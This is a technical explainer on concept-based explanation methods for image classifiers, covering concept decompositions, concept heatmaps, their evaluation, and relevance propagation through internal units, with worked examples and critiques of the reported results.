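Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because the regions with those values probably belong to other classes. When they kept the negative values, the error rate for locating objects with the maps rose from about 60 to 75 per cent.

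If the top of the network is just average pooling and a linear layer, the derivative is $w_k/N$ at every position, so $\alpha=w/N$. Grad-CAM then gives the class activation map, up to scale and with negative values set to zero. For any other top, $\alpha$ takes the place of $w$. The analyst splits $\alpha$ into concept vectors and a residual as before, but leaves out the ReLU because it would stop the concept maps from adding up to the whole map.

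With this extension, the weights $\alpha$ depend on the image, so the search for concepts has to start again for every photograph, and two pictures of the same class can have different lists of concepts. The contributions also no longer add up to the score, so percentages computed from them are shares of an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a partial linearisation of the layers above, which means that it approximates them by a weighted sum. For example, if those layers compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-3)$ from a single activation $a=4$, the score is 1. The derivative is also 1, so the map assigns the activation a contribution of $1\times4=4$.

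*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) shows when concept contributions add up to the class score and how far off they can be. It covers any method that encodes activations as amounts of each concept and then rebuilds the activations from those amounts, as a sparse autoencoder does. An analyst can score a concept by adding it to an empty baseline, by removing it from the full set, or by multiplying its amount by the gradient. If the decoder and the rest of the network are both affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), all three ways of scoring give the same result. The concepts' scores plus the baseline's score then equal the class score that the network gives the rebuilt activations.

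Any gap between this sum and the original score then comes from what was lost in rebuilding. The root-mean-square gap over the data is at most the length of $w$ times the reconstruction error. When Kůr and colleagues split a ResNet-50 just before its final layer, the actual gap was about a quarter of this limit. If the top or decoder isn't affine, the three scores can disagree, and the limit needs an extra term for curvature. With a nonlinear decoder, the extended limit was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error, so it held but would be of little use to a reviewer. Even in the affine case, the exact sum applies to class scores and not to the probabilities that networks usually display, because the softmax function that converts scores to probabilities is not affine.

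### When most of the score has no name

Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9 per cent for a ResNet50 trained to recognise scenes, so about two thirds of the score was not assigned to any of the 660 named objects and parts in the dictionary. The dictionary may lack concepts that people could name, or the network may use visual features that match no human concept. In the second case, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, even a vast dictionary might not bring the residual close to zero.

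A reviewer who sees "hedge 21 per cent, residual 46 per cent" can conclude that part of the score lies along the direction labelled "hedge", but not that the network recognises topiary gardens mainly by their hedges. Nor does a concept's absence from the list show that the network ignores it, because the evidence may be in the residual or may have been attributed to an overlapping vector. If the reviewer is worried about something the dictionary doesn't contain, such as a watermark, the named concepts can't rule it out, however sensible they look. The residual has its own heatmap, $r\cdot A_p$, which is worth looking at first when the residual holds so much of the score.

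A small residual would not by itself show that the named concepts explain the prediction either. The last feature map of a ResNet50 has 2,048 channels, so if negative coefficients were allowed, any 2,048 linearly independent vectors would reproduce the class weights exactly, whatever concepts they were named after. Limiting the number and sign of the coefficients makes the residual informative, but also helps keep it large.

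The named part can still point to problems. VGG16 and ResNet18 classified some photographs correctly but with different explanations. VGG16's evidence included "airplane" for a crosswalk and "sofa" for a market, while ResNet18 seemed to use more relevant concepts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that VGG16 may sometimes be right for the wrong reasons. Both networks misclassified a recreation room where playing cards covered a table. ResNet18 classified it as an art school, with evidence from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG16 as a cafeteria, with evidence from "table", "chair" and "map". These lists make the mistakes understandable. On average, crowdworkers found such explanations more reasonable than a single heatmap.

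The "airplane" result has more than one possible explanation. Photographs of aeroplanes often show tarmac with painted lines, so the "airplane" vector may partly stand for those. The dictionary contained only objects and parts, so a striped texture could only be credited to some object that tends to appear with it. The decomposition also used the Grad-CAM approximation, because VGG16 has dense layers on top. The result doesn't establish that the network was detecting aeroplanes, but it is a good reason to test VGG16 on crosswalks with and without the suspected cue.

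Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a further doubt about the named part. For ten scene classes, they compared how easily a classifier can learn the class with how easily it can learn the five concepts that contribute most to the explanation, using a measure of precision that corrects for how common each one is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, while its top concepts scored 39.9 ("toilet"), 18.8 ("shower"), 12.6 ("countertop"), 11.1 ("bathtub") and 9.6 ("screen door"). All ten classes had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. A network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising screen doors if it is much better at recognising bathrooms. A badly learned "screen door" vector more likely stands for some mixture of things found in bathrooms, and its share of the score belongs to that mixture. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier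 to learn than the class, and choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data.

### Subspaces instead of single directions

A single vector may also be too narrow to represent a concept. Wheels seen from the side and from the front may activate different combinations of channels, and any part of the pattern that the vector misses ends up in the residual. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore defines a concept as a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of several directions.

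The method needs no labelled concepts. It collects activations from many positions in many images and groups them by sparse subspace clustering, which represents each activation vector using a combination of as few others as possible. Vectors that can be built from one another probably lie in the same subspace, so they go into the same cluster. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions within each cluster, which define the concept. People name the concept afterwards from its strongest examples.

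To make the score add up, Vielhaben and colleagues add one more subspace, the orthogonal complement, which contains every direction at right angles to all the concepts. As long as the concepts don't overlap in a shared direction, there is only one way to write the average activations as a sum of parts, one from each subspace:

$$a=a^{(1)}+\dots+a^{(n)}+a^{\perp}$$

Multiplying by the class weights splits the score:

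$$f=w\cdot a^{(1)}+\dots+w\cdot a^{(n)}+w\cdot a^{\perp}+b$$

Splitting the score in the same way at each position, before averaging, gives a relevance heatmap for each concept. A separate activation map shows the length of the concept's part at each position, whether or not that part raises the class score. Across the test images, the positive part of the relevance maps had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the activation maps.

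Unlike Zhou's method, which splits the weights, this one splits the activations. The two methods give the same results when the vectors are at right angles, but otherwise they can differ. In the living-room example with the new "cushion" vector, the activations $(1,\,0.5,\,1)$ equal $1/3$ of "sofa" plus $5/6$ of "cushion" plus $(0,0,1)$. Multiplying each part by the weights gives contributions of 1 for "sofa", 3 for "cushion" and 1 for the complement. The share of "sofa" is therefore 20 per cent, compared with 7 per cent under Zhou's method with the same vectors.

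For a whole class, Vielhaben and colleagues measure how much of the weight vector the concepts cover:

$$\eta=1-\frac{\lVert w^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of the weights in the complement. This completeness score is a property of the class, and it can differ a lot from the share explained in one image. In the example it is $1-1/14$, or about 93 per cent, although the complement supplies 20 per cent of the score.

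One example is a photograph of a police van, classified by a ResNet50 with an improved training procedure. Five concepts were enough to reach a completeness of 0.5. Judging by their strongest examples, they could stand for windows with livery, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most. Only the complement, which mainly covered the background, counted against the class.

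On average over ten classes, the method needed 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, while principal component analysis needed 146.7 single directions, so the method gives a person far fewer items to examine. But each concept had 44.2 dimensions on average, so together the concepts cover roughly 210 dimensions, more than the 146.7 covered by the single directions. A concept with 44 dimensions can also combine several things that a person would want to keep separate.

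Completeness depended heavily on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 in the standard ResNet50 but only 0.49 in the newer version with improved training. Across the ten classes, thirty concepts in the newer version gave a lower completeness than three in the standard one, though the newer version was more accurate (84 against 80 per cent).

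Even randomly chosen subspaces would give an exact sum, because the complement takes whatever the concepts leave over. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good. Kůr and colleagues treat the method as a case of exact reconstruction and say that the meaning of the concepts needs separate evaluation. Vielhaben and colleagues ran one such evaluation. They removed each image's concept regions in order of relevance, filled the gaps with plausible surroundings and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. Among the methods that found more than one relevant concept, theirs caused the steepest fall. This is stronger evidence for the regions than for the concepts' names, because the test removes patches of the image rather than the concept's subspace.

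In the same test, versions that forced the concepts to be at right angles found only one relevant concept per image. For a golden retriever, they did not separate the head from the fur. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the constraint hides the natural similarity between related concepts.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless gets several distinct concepts from orthogonal subspaces, probably because it chooses them differently. The orthogonal version of MCD adds subspaces one at a time, always taking the one that increases completeness most, which favours a single dominant concept. Chormai and colleagues optimise all the subspaces together for high relevance to the prediction and balance between them. For VGG16's "basketball" score, four subspaces corresponded to the court, the players'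 outfits, their faces and the ball.

Their method also works at earlier layers, with nonlinear layers above. It takes the relevance $R_j$ that an attribution method gives each activation $a_j$, and sets $c_j=R_j/a_j$ for the active units and zero for the rest. If the columns of the matrix $U_k$ span subspace $k$, the relevance of that concept is

$$R_k=(U_k^{\top}a)\cdot(U_k^{\top}c)$$

Because the subspaces are at right angles to each other and together fill the whole space, the values $R_k$ add up to the same total as the values $R_j$. Whether that total equals the class score depends on the attribution method.

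Chormai and colleagues compared their subspaces with Zhou's concept vectors on seven scene classes by removing the patches that each concept's heatmap ranked highest. Their subspaces scored 2.16, Zhou's vectors 2.57 and random subspaces 3.23, where lower is better. The error bars were as large as 0.40, so the advantage over Zhou's vectors is modest.

### Starting from segments people can recognise

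The subspaces that MCD finds can be hard to interpret. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) keeps MCD's arithmetic but derives the concepts from image segments. Its method, HU-MCD, first cuts 400 images per class into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. It then runs each segment through the classifier separately, clusters the activations, and builds subspaces and a complement as MCD does.

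When a segment is run separately, a grey or black background in the rest of the image can affect the prediction, and so can the segment's outline. HU-MCD passes a mask through the network along with the image and discards activations that depend only on the hidden area. It applies the mask after the first convolutional layer, because stricter masking would blur the shape of small parts such as tyres.

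Grobrügge and colleagues tested the result with 41 people. Each participant saw an image with one region highlighted and picked the best match from five concepts, each shown as a group of examples. They chose correctly 70 per cent of the time with HU-MCD, 31 per cent with MCD, and 43 per cent with ACE, an older method that also clusters segments. Guessing would give 20 per cent. Participants had marked about half of MCD's concepts as recognisable, but many looked so alike that people could not tell them apart. The researchers also deleted concepts from 500 images in ten classes, in order of importance, and the network's accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with either of the other methods.

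One concept for the class "tailed frog" was a human hand, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. A reviewer could use the hand concept's relevance score to decide whether to test the classifier on photos of frogs with no hand in them.

The clearer pictures are somewhat less faithful to the classifier. The segments follow boundaries that people would draw, and the classifier may divide the image differently. Vielhaben and colleagues had made the same objection to ACE. The sum is also exact only for the activations that the method splits, which come from one masked segment at a time. The classifier doesn't score a photograph by adding up the scores of its segments, so these contributions may not add up to the score for the whole photograph. Like MCD, HU-MCD can calculate contributions only at a layer where all later operations are linear.

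## Attributing a concept detector's score to pixels

To make a heatmap for a concept, an analyst can attach a concept detector to any layer and apply an ordinary heatmap method to the detector's score. This involves only the layers between the image and the detector, so the analyst can ignore the layers above. Those layers would have to be linear to split a class score into an exact sum over concepts.

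### The general recipe

For a concept vector $v$ and the layer's activations $a(x)$ for image $x$, the number to explain is the score $s(x)=v\cdot a(x)$. Its gradient for a pixel $x_i$ is a weighted sum of the activations' gradients:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}=\sum_k v_k\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Occlusion only requires running the network up to the chosen layer. Relevance propagation first assigns each activation a share $v_k a_k$, so that the shares add up to the score, and then passes the shares down to the pixels. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use relevance propagation and note that it also covers single units, since a unit is a vector with a one in its own place and zeros elsewhere. Achtibat and colleagues found that starting from a filter's activations in this way locates the important features more precisely than enlarging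 its feature map to the size of the image.

In photographs of skin lesions, coloured plasters tend to appear next to harmless lesions and rulers next to malignant ones, so a network can learn to rely on these objects instead of the skin. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) trains concept vectors for plasters, rulers and skin markers and draws a heatmap for each. Each vector comes from a different layer of the same VGG-16.

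Pahde and colleagues tested how much the choice of layer matters by adding marks to images, so that they knew exactly where each mark was. The maps located a timestamp best from the middle layers and a black, microscope-like circle best from earlier ones. The best layer for locating a mark could also differ from the best layer for finding the images that contain it. For the circle, the overlap between map and mark was low at every layer because the maps highlighted only the circle's border. This is not necessarily a fault in the maps, since the border may be enough to detect the circle.

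### Gradients against occlusion

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, compared gradients and occlusion on the same detectors. Their gradient version first simplifies the concept vector by keeping only the units with the largest weights, using the 90th percentile as the cut-off. It then adds random noise $g_j$ to the image 15 times and averages the squared gradients:

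$$m=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\left(\frac{\partial\, a_C(x+g_j)}{\partial\,(x+g_j)}\right)^2$$

Here $a_C$ is the activations of the remaining units. Averaging reduces the speckle that single gradients produce. A variant uses the variance of the 15 gradients instead of their mean square.

The simplified formula differentiates the remaining activations rather than the detector's score, so a unit's weight determines whether the unit counts but not how much. Squaring also removes the sign, so the result doesn't distinguish pixels that raise an activation from pixels that lower it.

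The occlusion version slides a black 30 × 30 pixel square across the image in 10-pixel steps and records the change in the detector's score at each position. A 224 × 224 pixel image would take about 400 runs of the network. Smaller squares and steps would give a finer map but need more runs.

To score the maps, Lucieri and colleagues built the Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB), which contains artificial images loosely modelled on skin lesions. In each image, a large coloured shape on a black background represents the lesion, and smaller shapes inside it represent the signs a doctor would look for. Combinations of small shapes determine the class. For example, a hexagon with a star means class 1, and a pentagon with a tripod means class 2. The small shapes are semi-transparent and can overlap, and further shapes serve as distractions. The researchers trained three networks to predict the classes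 and trained detectors for ten small shapes, then compared the maps with the smallest circle around each shape.

The results were best in SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks. On average, occlusion found 68 per cent of the circles' area (the recall), while the two gradient versions found 38 and 36 per cent. For most of the shapes that determine the class, occlusion found over 80 per cent. The gradient maps were scattered and often highlighted other shapes.

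The best overlap (IoU) was only 26 per cent, also from occlusion, but the scoring procedure explains part of this. It kept the top 2 per cent of pixels in every map, regardless of the shape's size. If a circle covers 1 per cent of the image, the overlap can't exceed 50 per cent, even when the kept pixels include the whole circle. The circles also include pixels that don't belong to the shape. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the overlap itself, and occlusion clearly did best, at least for small objects on a plain background. The black square used for occlusion blends into such a background, but on a photograph it introduces a new object, which Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge can distort the score.

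The detectors in SE-ResNeXt-50 were right 72.8 per cent of the time on average, against 85.7 per cent in VGG16, yet the maps were better in SE-ResNeXt-50. The researchers conclude from the maps that the more complex network represents the concepts best. VGG16 would rank higher on detector accuracy, so a reviewer can't substitute one measure for the other.

### The detector that found beards

Lucieri and colleagues then used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "lipstick". They trained a network that classified gender with 98.6 per cent accuracy, and attached detectors for the other attributes. The detectors for facial hair were all more than 80 per cent accurate. But the maps for "sideburns" picked out beards in general, never sideburns, and the maps for "goatee" and "moustache" seldom differed.

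The detector therefore needs a new name. Otherwise, a later report of how much "sideburns" add to the score for "male" would actually describe the effect of beards. The problem didn't show up in the detector's accuracy, probably because men with sideburns often have beards too, so a beard detector gets most of the "sideburns" labels right.

It is less clear what the map shows about the network. Lucieri and colleagues think it likely that the network learned a general idea of facial hair, since telling styles apart would not help it classify gender. But the network might separate the styles, and the detector might rely on the beard because it was the easier cue. A reviewer could test this by training a new detector on men with sideburns but no beard, and men with beards but no sideburns. If the new detector works on unseen portraits, the network already encoded the difference between the styles.

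The occlusion maps for "lipstick" highlighted the lips, as expected, and those for "bald" highlighted the forehead and scalp, although the "bald" detector often also responded to hats. The gradient maps for "lipstick" often included the cheeks, and those for "bald" consistently failed. CelebA has no outlines of these features, so these judgements were made by eye.

### How the vector changes the map

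Changing the concept vector can also change the map for the same network and image. In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of finding the vector in SSD, a network that draws boxes around objects. They used a linear classifier, as Kim and colleagues did; Net2Vec, which learns from outlined concepts; and a "pattern" vector, which for yes-or-no labels points along the difference of means. They scored each map by how much of its positive relevance fell inside the concept's outline.

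Net2Vec had the best score for most concepts in its best layer, as expected of a method that learns from outlines. Net2Vec detectors that did well in training also tended to give well-placed maps. The linear classifier showed no such link, which is consistent with the mismatch in SCDB. The pattern vectors gave maps that changed little from layer to layer, but most were scattered and included other parts of the object or the background. The pattern vectors did best for "plant", where the other methods did poorly.

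Motzkus and colleagues also sorted images by the strength of the network's relevance along the "wheel" vector. Images with similar values tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar vehicles. A weak map for one photograph may therefore mean that the vector represents a different view of a wheel, rather than that the network failed to detect the wheel.

Motzkus and colleagues depart from the general recipe by starting the relevance at a detected object, propagating it down to the concept's layer, and projecting it onto the concept vector before continuing to the pixels. Their maps therefore show, more narrowly, which pixels mattered to a particular detection through a particular concept. For some detected people, the maps for "surfboard", "skis" and "stop sign" highlighted those objects, and Motzkus and colleagues conclude that the network uses them to detect people.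 This is plausible, because people and surfboards often appear together in the training images, but it would still be worth removing the surfboard to see whether the score for "person" falls.

### Carrying the score through a factorisation

A detector's score is a weighted sum, which is easy to differentiate. The amounts in a matrix factorisation are not, because each one depends on all the others. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, solved this problem for non-negative factorisation. Their method collects the images that a network assigns to a class, cuts random crops from them, and factorises the crops' average activations into 25 concept vectors, the columns of a matrix $W$. For a new image with activations $a$, it finds the amounts $u$ that rebuild $a$ best without going below zero:

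$$\min_{u\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\lVert a-Wu\rVert^2$$

A heatmap needs to know how $u$ changes with the pixels. The chain rule splits this into two steps:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial u}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

The second factor is ordinary backpropagation. The first is the difficulty, since a solver finds $u$ by repeated small adjustments. Fel and colleagues avoid tracing those adjustments by using implicit differentiation, which works from the conditions that the finished solution must meet. Let $W_+$ contain only the concept vectors with positive amounts $u_+$. At the solution, the remaining error is at right angles to each of these vectors, so

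$$W_+^{\top}(a-W_+u_+)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_+=(W_+^{\top}W_+)^{-1}W_+^{\top}a$$

As long as the vectors are linearly independent and a small change doesn't switch any concept on or off, $\partial u_+/\partial a$ is the matrix that multiplies $a$. A concept whose amount stays at zero has a gradient of zero and an empty map.

The living-room example from the previous section makes the effect visible. With "sofa" at $(1,0,0)$, "cushion" at $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and both amounts positive, the solution is

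$$u_{\text{cushion}}=1.67\,a_2,\qquad u_{\text{sofa}}=a_1-1.33\,a_2$$

A plain detector with the "sofa" vector would output $a_1$ and ignore the second channel. The factorisation assigns part of the first channel to "cushion", so pixels that raise the second channel lower the "sofa" score. The heatmap for "sofa" therefore depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary, just as its share of the class score did.

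Occlusion methods also work here, since they only need to solve for $u$ again after each change to the image. In either case, the map explains the concept's amount, not the prediction. To measure the effect on the prediction, Fel and colleagues multiply the amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, run the rest of the network, and calculate how much of the variation in the output involves each concept. The class score fell faster when they removed concepts in order of this measure than in order of Kim and colleagues' sensitivity scores.

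The best-known example from Fel and colleagues is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap did not show why. The two most influential concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants", were located on the ground and on the astronaut's legs. The training pictures of shovels often show people in padded trousers clearing snow. The explanation is convincing partly because the concepts came from images the network had classified as shovels, so nobody had to think of ski pants beforehand. But the names are still the researchers' interpretation of the crops. Fel and colleagues warn that some concepts are hard to name, which can invite confirmation bias, and that a factorisation is not guaranteed to have a unique solution, though theirs varied little between runs.

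### Reading the location off the feature maps

Some methods skip the journey back to the pixels and enlarge a map from the concept's own layer. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, start with a difference-of-means vector and average it over all positions, which leaves one weight $q_k$ for each channel. The concept map at position $p$ is

$$M_p=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k q_k\,A_{p,k}\Bigr)$$

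This is Grad-CAM's formula with the concept's weights in place of the class gradients. The map takes little compute and doesn't depend on any class. But its resolution is limited to that of the layer's grid, and it shows where the layer's activations match the concept, which may not be where the evidence is in the image.

Many heatmaps stretch their colours so that the highest value is always bright red, which makes a faint trace of a concept look like a strong one. De Santis and colleagues prevent this with a fixed scale. They draw a map for every example image of the concept and calculate each map's mean, giving more weight to high values. The median of these means sets the top of the scale, and the same calculation on the random images sets the bottom. A map for a new image can then stay dark, and a reviewer can compare maps between images.

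The method also estimates how much the concept contributed to a class. It uses integrated gradients, which raise the activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and add up the effect on the class score along the way. With $G_{p,k}$ for the resulting contribution of channel $k$ at position $p$, scaled and without negative values, the concept's contribution is

$$\sum_p \hat M_p\sum_k \hat q_k\,G_{p,k}$$

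where $\hat M$ and $\hat q$ are the map and the weights scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a photograph of an ox that a network mistook for a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. These contributions need not add up, because concepts can overlap.

To check the numbers, De Santis and colleagues trained five small networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. In four of the training sets, they stamped a coloured letter on 25 to 100 per cent of the pictures: C for cucumber, T for taxi and Z for zebra. They then tested the networks on pictures with the wrong letters. If a network still classified these correctly, it relied more on the object than on the letter.

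The estimated contributions mostly followed the accuracies. The network trained with letters on every picture unexpectedly answered "zebra" whenever there was no C and no T, with or without a Z, and the method accordingly gave the Z a contribution close to zero. However, its maps could not have shown that the network was responding to the absence of the C and T. The method also discards negative contributions when there are more than two classes, so a reviewer won't see concepts that count against an answer.

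*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) locates concepts using feature maps, without a detector. It enlarges the feature maps of several layers to the size of the image and stacks them, giving each pixel a list of activations. It then clusters these lists to find the concepts, and assigns each pixel in a new image to the closest cluster. Because the concepts come with locations, the researchers can compare them with the known parts of synthetic images automatically rather than by eye. Such a map groups pixels that the network encodes alike, but doesn't rank them by how much they contributed to a score.

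### ConEx, step by step

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine concept maps with class relevance and need no hand-picked examples. The method has five steps.

The method first uses a language model, GPT-4o, to list visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "friendly expression" for a golden retriever. GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that takes text as input, then looks for each attribute in the images of the class and outlines it. The method keeps an attribute if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15 per cent of the images and the outlines cover at least 20 per cent of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

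ConEx then computes a concept vector from 100 segments of concept $k$ and 100 segments of other concepts. It masks each segment's surroundings at every layer, so the activations come almost entirely from inside the segment. The vector is again a difference of means, and averaging it over positions gives one weight $q_{k,h}$ per channel $h$, as in Visual-TCAV. Using segments partly fixes the scattered maps that Motzkus and colleagues saw with pattern vectors, because the means now include almost no background. Vectors computed from segments had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with the activations of unseen segments of the same concept, compared with 0.59 for vectors computed from whole images.

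For a new image, ConEx draws a presence map, scaled by a constant $n_k$ from the concept's own examples and capped at 1:

$$M_{k,p}=\min\Bigl(1,\;\frac{1}{n_k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_h q_{k,h}A_{p,h}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

It then multiplies the presence map by the relevance $S^c_{p,h}$ that relevance propagation assigns to each activation for class $c$:

$$I^c_{k,p}=M_{k,p}\sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}(q_{k,h})\,S^c_{p,h}$$

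A position scores highly only if the concept is present there and the channels that represent it also matter to the class. A clearly visible beak should therefore score low if the network doesn't use it to predict the class.

Finally, ConEx blacks out the region where the presence map is above its own average and measures how far the class probability falls. With $P_c(x)$ for the original probability and $P_c(x\setminus k)$ for the probability without the region, the concept's weight and the final map are

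$$w^c_k=\frac{P_c(x)-P_c(x\setminus k)}{P_c(x)},\qquad F^c_p=\sum_k w^c_k\,I^c_{k,p}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the weight is 0.25. The weight belongs to the region and not strictly to the concept. "Yellow beak" and "long beak" would black out much the same pixels and get much the same weight, even if the network cared only about the colour.

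The choice of concepts also limits what a reviewer can discover. GPT-4o proposes what a class ought to look like, and the coverage rule favours parts of the object, so a watermark or a pair of ski pants is unlikely to be among the concepts. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that their maps leave out spurious correlations, but this is a serious drawback for an audit, because a faithful map should include the background if the network uses it.

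For vision transformers, ConEx provides only concept vectors and explanations of whole classes. It gives no local maps because positions in these networks' layers match the image only loosely. Elisha and colleagues consider it an open problem to separate several concepts in such a layer. Plain occlusion would still be possible, since it uses a detector's score and doesn't require the layer to have a spatial layout.

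### Does masking favour a method that masks?

Elisha and colleagues scored the maps with deletion and insertion tests. Deletion removes the map's highest-scoring pixels first and records the class score as it falls. Insertion starts with the pixels removed and restores them in the same order. Each test measures the area under the class-score curve, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. On ImageNet, ConEx beat all eight heatmap methods it was compared with. The closest was IIA (iterated integrated attributions), an earlier method by some of the same researchers.

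| Network | Test | Grad-CAM | IIA | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Insertion | 54.81 | 58.03 | 59.11 |
| ResNet50 | Deletion | 12.74 | 9.53 | 8.49 |
| DenseNet121 | Insertion | 55.12 | 58.76 | 59.32 |
| DenseNet121 | Deletion | 12.51 | 9.62 | 8.33 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Insertion | 54.23 | 58.12 | 58.77 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Deletion | 12.96 | 9.35 | 8.44 |

The lead over Grad-CAM is more than four points everywhere, but the lead over IIA is only about one point and depends on the thresholds for choosing concepts. On a smaller sample with ResNet50, raising both thresholds to 40 per cent gave 57.41 for insertion and 10.59 for deletion, and lowering them to 5 and 10 per cent gave 56.81 and 11.82. All four figures are worse than IIA's in the table.

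The tests may also favor ConEx unfairly over Grad-CAM, because ConEx sets its weights in a very similar way, by removing parts of the same image and measuring the same network's class probability. Suppose that blacking out one concept lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20 and blacking out another lowers it to 0.72. The weights are 0.75 and 0.10, so, other things being equal, the first concept's pixels rank highest in the final map. The deletion test then removes those pixels first, and ConEx has already measured that removing them lowers the probability. Grad-CAM builds its map without such measurements.

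The advantage is limited because a weight multiplies a whole concept map by one number, so it can change the order of the concepts but not the order of pixels within a concept. Masking also doesn't guarantee a good score. RISE, which builds its heatmap entirely from the effects of random masks, scored 53.96 and 13.26 on ResNet50, slightly worse than Grad-CAM. Measuring the effect of removing a region is a legitimate way to find out what the network's output depends on. The only problem is that the evaluation then uses the same kind of measurement.

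The experiments don't reveal how much the weights contribute. Elisha and colleagues replaced the relevance scores inside ConEx with those of other heatmap methods, and each method improved over its standalone version:

| Source of class relevance | Insertion alone | Insertion in ConEx | Deletion alone | Deletion in ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
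| IIA | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |

SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution by combining many altered images, gains more than nine points on insertion. Much of this gain must come from something all the ConEx versions share, which could be the presence maps, the masking weights, or both. A second experiment again kept the weights but replaced the concept vectors with those of Visual-TCAV and three other methods. Insertion fell from 59.21 to between 56.98 and 58.16, so the vectors matter, but the weights could still account for much of the lead over Grad-CAM.

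Elisha and colleagues repeated the tests with other fillings for the removed areas, including noise, blur and patches from the training images, and found the same ranking of methods. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on using black squares. But the test is still not independent of the weights, because it still scores methods on what the weights measured. FunnyBirds, a benchmark of synthetic birds on which ConEx also did well, has the same limitation because it too relies largely on removing parts.

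A simple comparison could help explain ConEx's lead. Researchers could run ConEx with every weight set to 1 and give the competing methods weights from masking regions of similar size. If ConEx still scored higher, the concepts would explain its lead. Until someone reports that result, the scores support the complete procedure but don't show that the individual concept maps are more faithful than an ordinary heatmap.

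## Tracing relevance back through one internal unit

A heatmap for a concept detector depends only on the layers below the detector, so it looks the same whether or not the rest of the network uses the concept. Relevance propagation can also include the upper layers. It starts from the class score, and an analyst can limit it to the part of the score that passed through one chosen unit. The map then shows which pixels supported the class through that unit.

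### Dividing a score in proportion

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, runs the network once as usual and then works backwards. In the forward run, an input with activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$ contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and the contributions add up to $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}$. Suppose unit $j$ has already received a relevance of $R_j$ from the layer above. The method passes this down in proportion to the contributions, and each input adds up what it receives:

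$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

At the output, the relevance is the class score. The fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1, so each unit passes on all the relevance it receives and the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In practice, a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator prevents division by zero but absorbs a little of the relevance.

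In a small example, both inputs are 1 and there are two hidden units:

$$h_1=2x_1+x_2=3,\qquad h_2=3x_2=3,\qquad f=h_1+2h_2=9$$

The output passes 3 to $h_1$ and 6 to $h_2$. Two thirds of $h_1$ came from $x_1$ and one third from $x_2$, so $x_1$ receives 2 and $x_2$ receives 1. All 6 at $h_2$ go to $x_2$.

| Route | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Through $h_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| Through $h_2$ | 0 | 6 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 2 | 7 |

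The ordinary heatmap contains only the last row. It shows that $x_2$ matters more than $x_1$, but not that $x_2$ matters through both $h_1$ and $h_2$. If $h_1$ responds to stripes and $h_2$ to the colour red, a reviewer who sees only (2, 7) can't tell that $x_2$ matters mainly because of its colour.

### Blocking the other routes

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the rows of that table apart. It adds a mask $m_j$ to the backward pass, which is 1 for the units under inspection and 0 for the rest of their layer:

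$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j(x\mid\theta)$$

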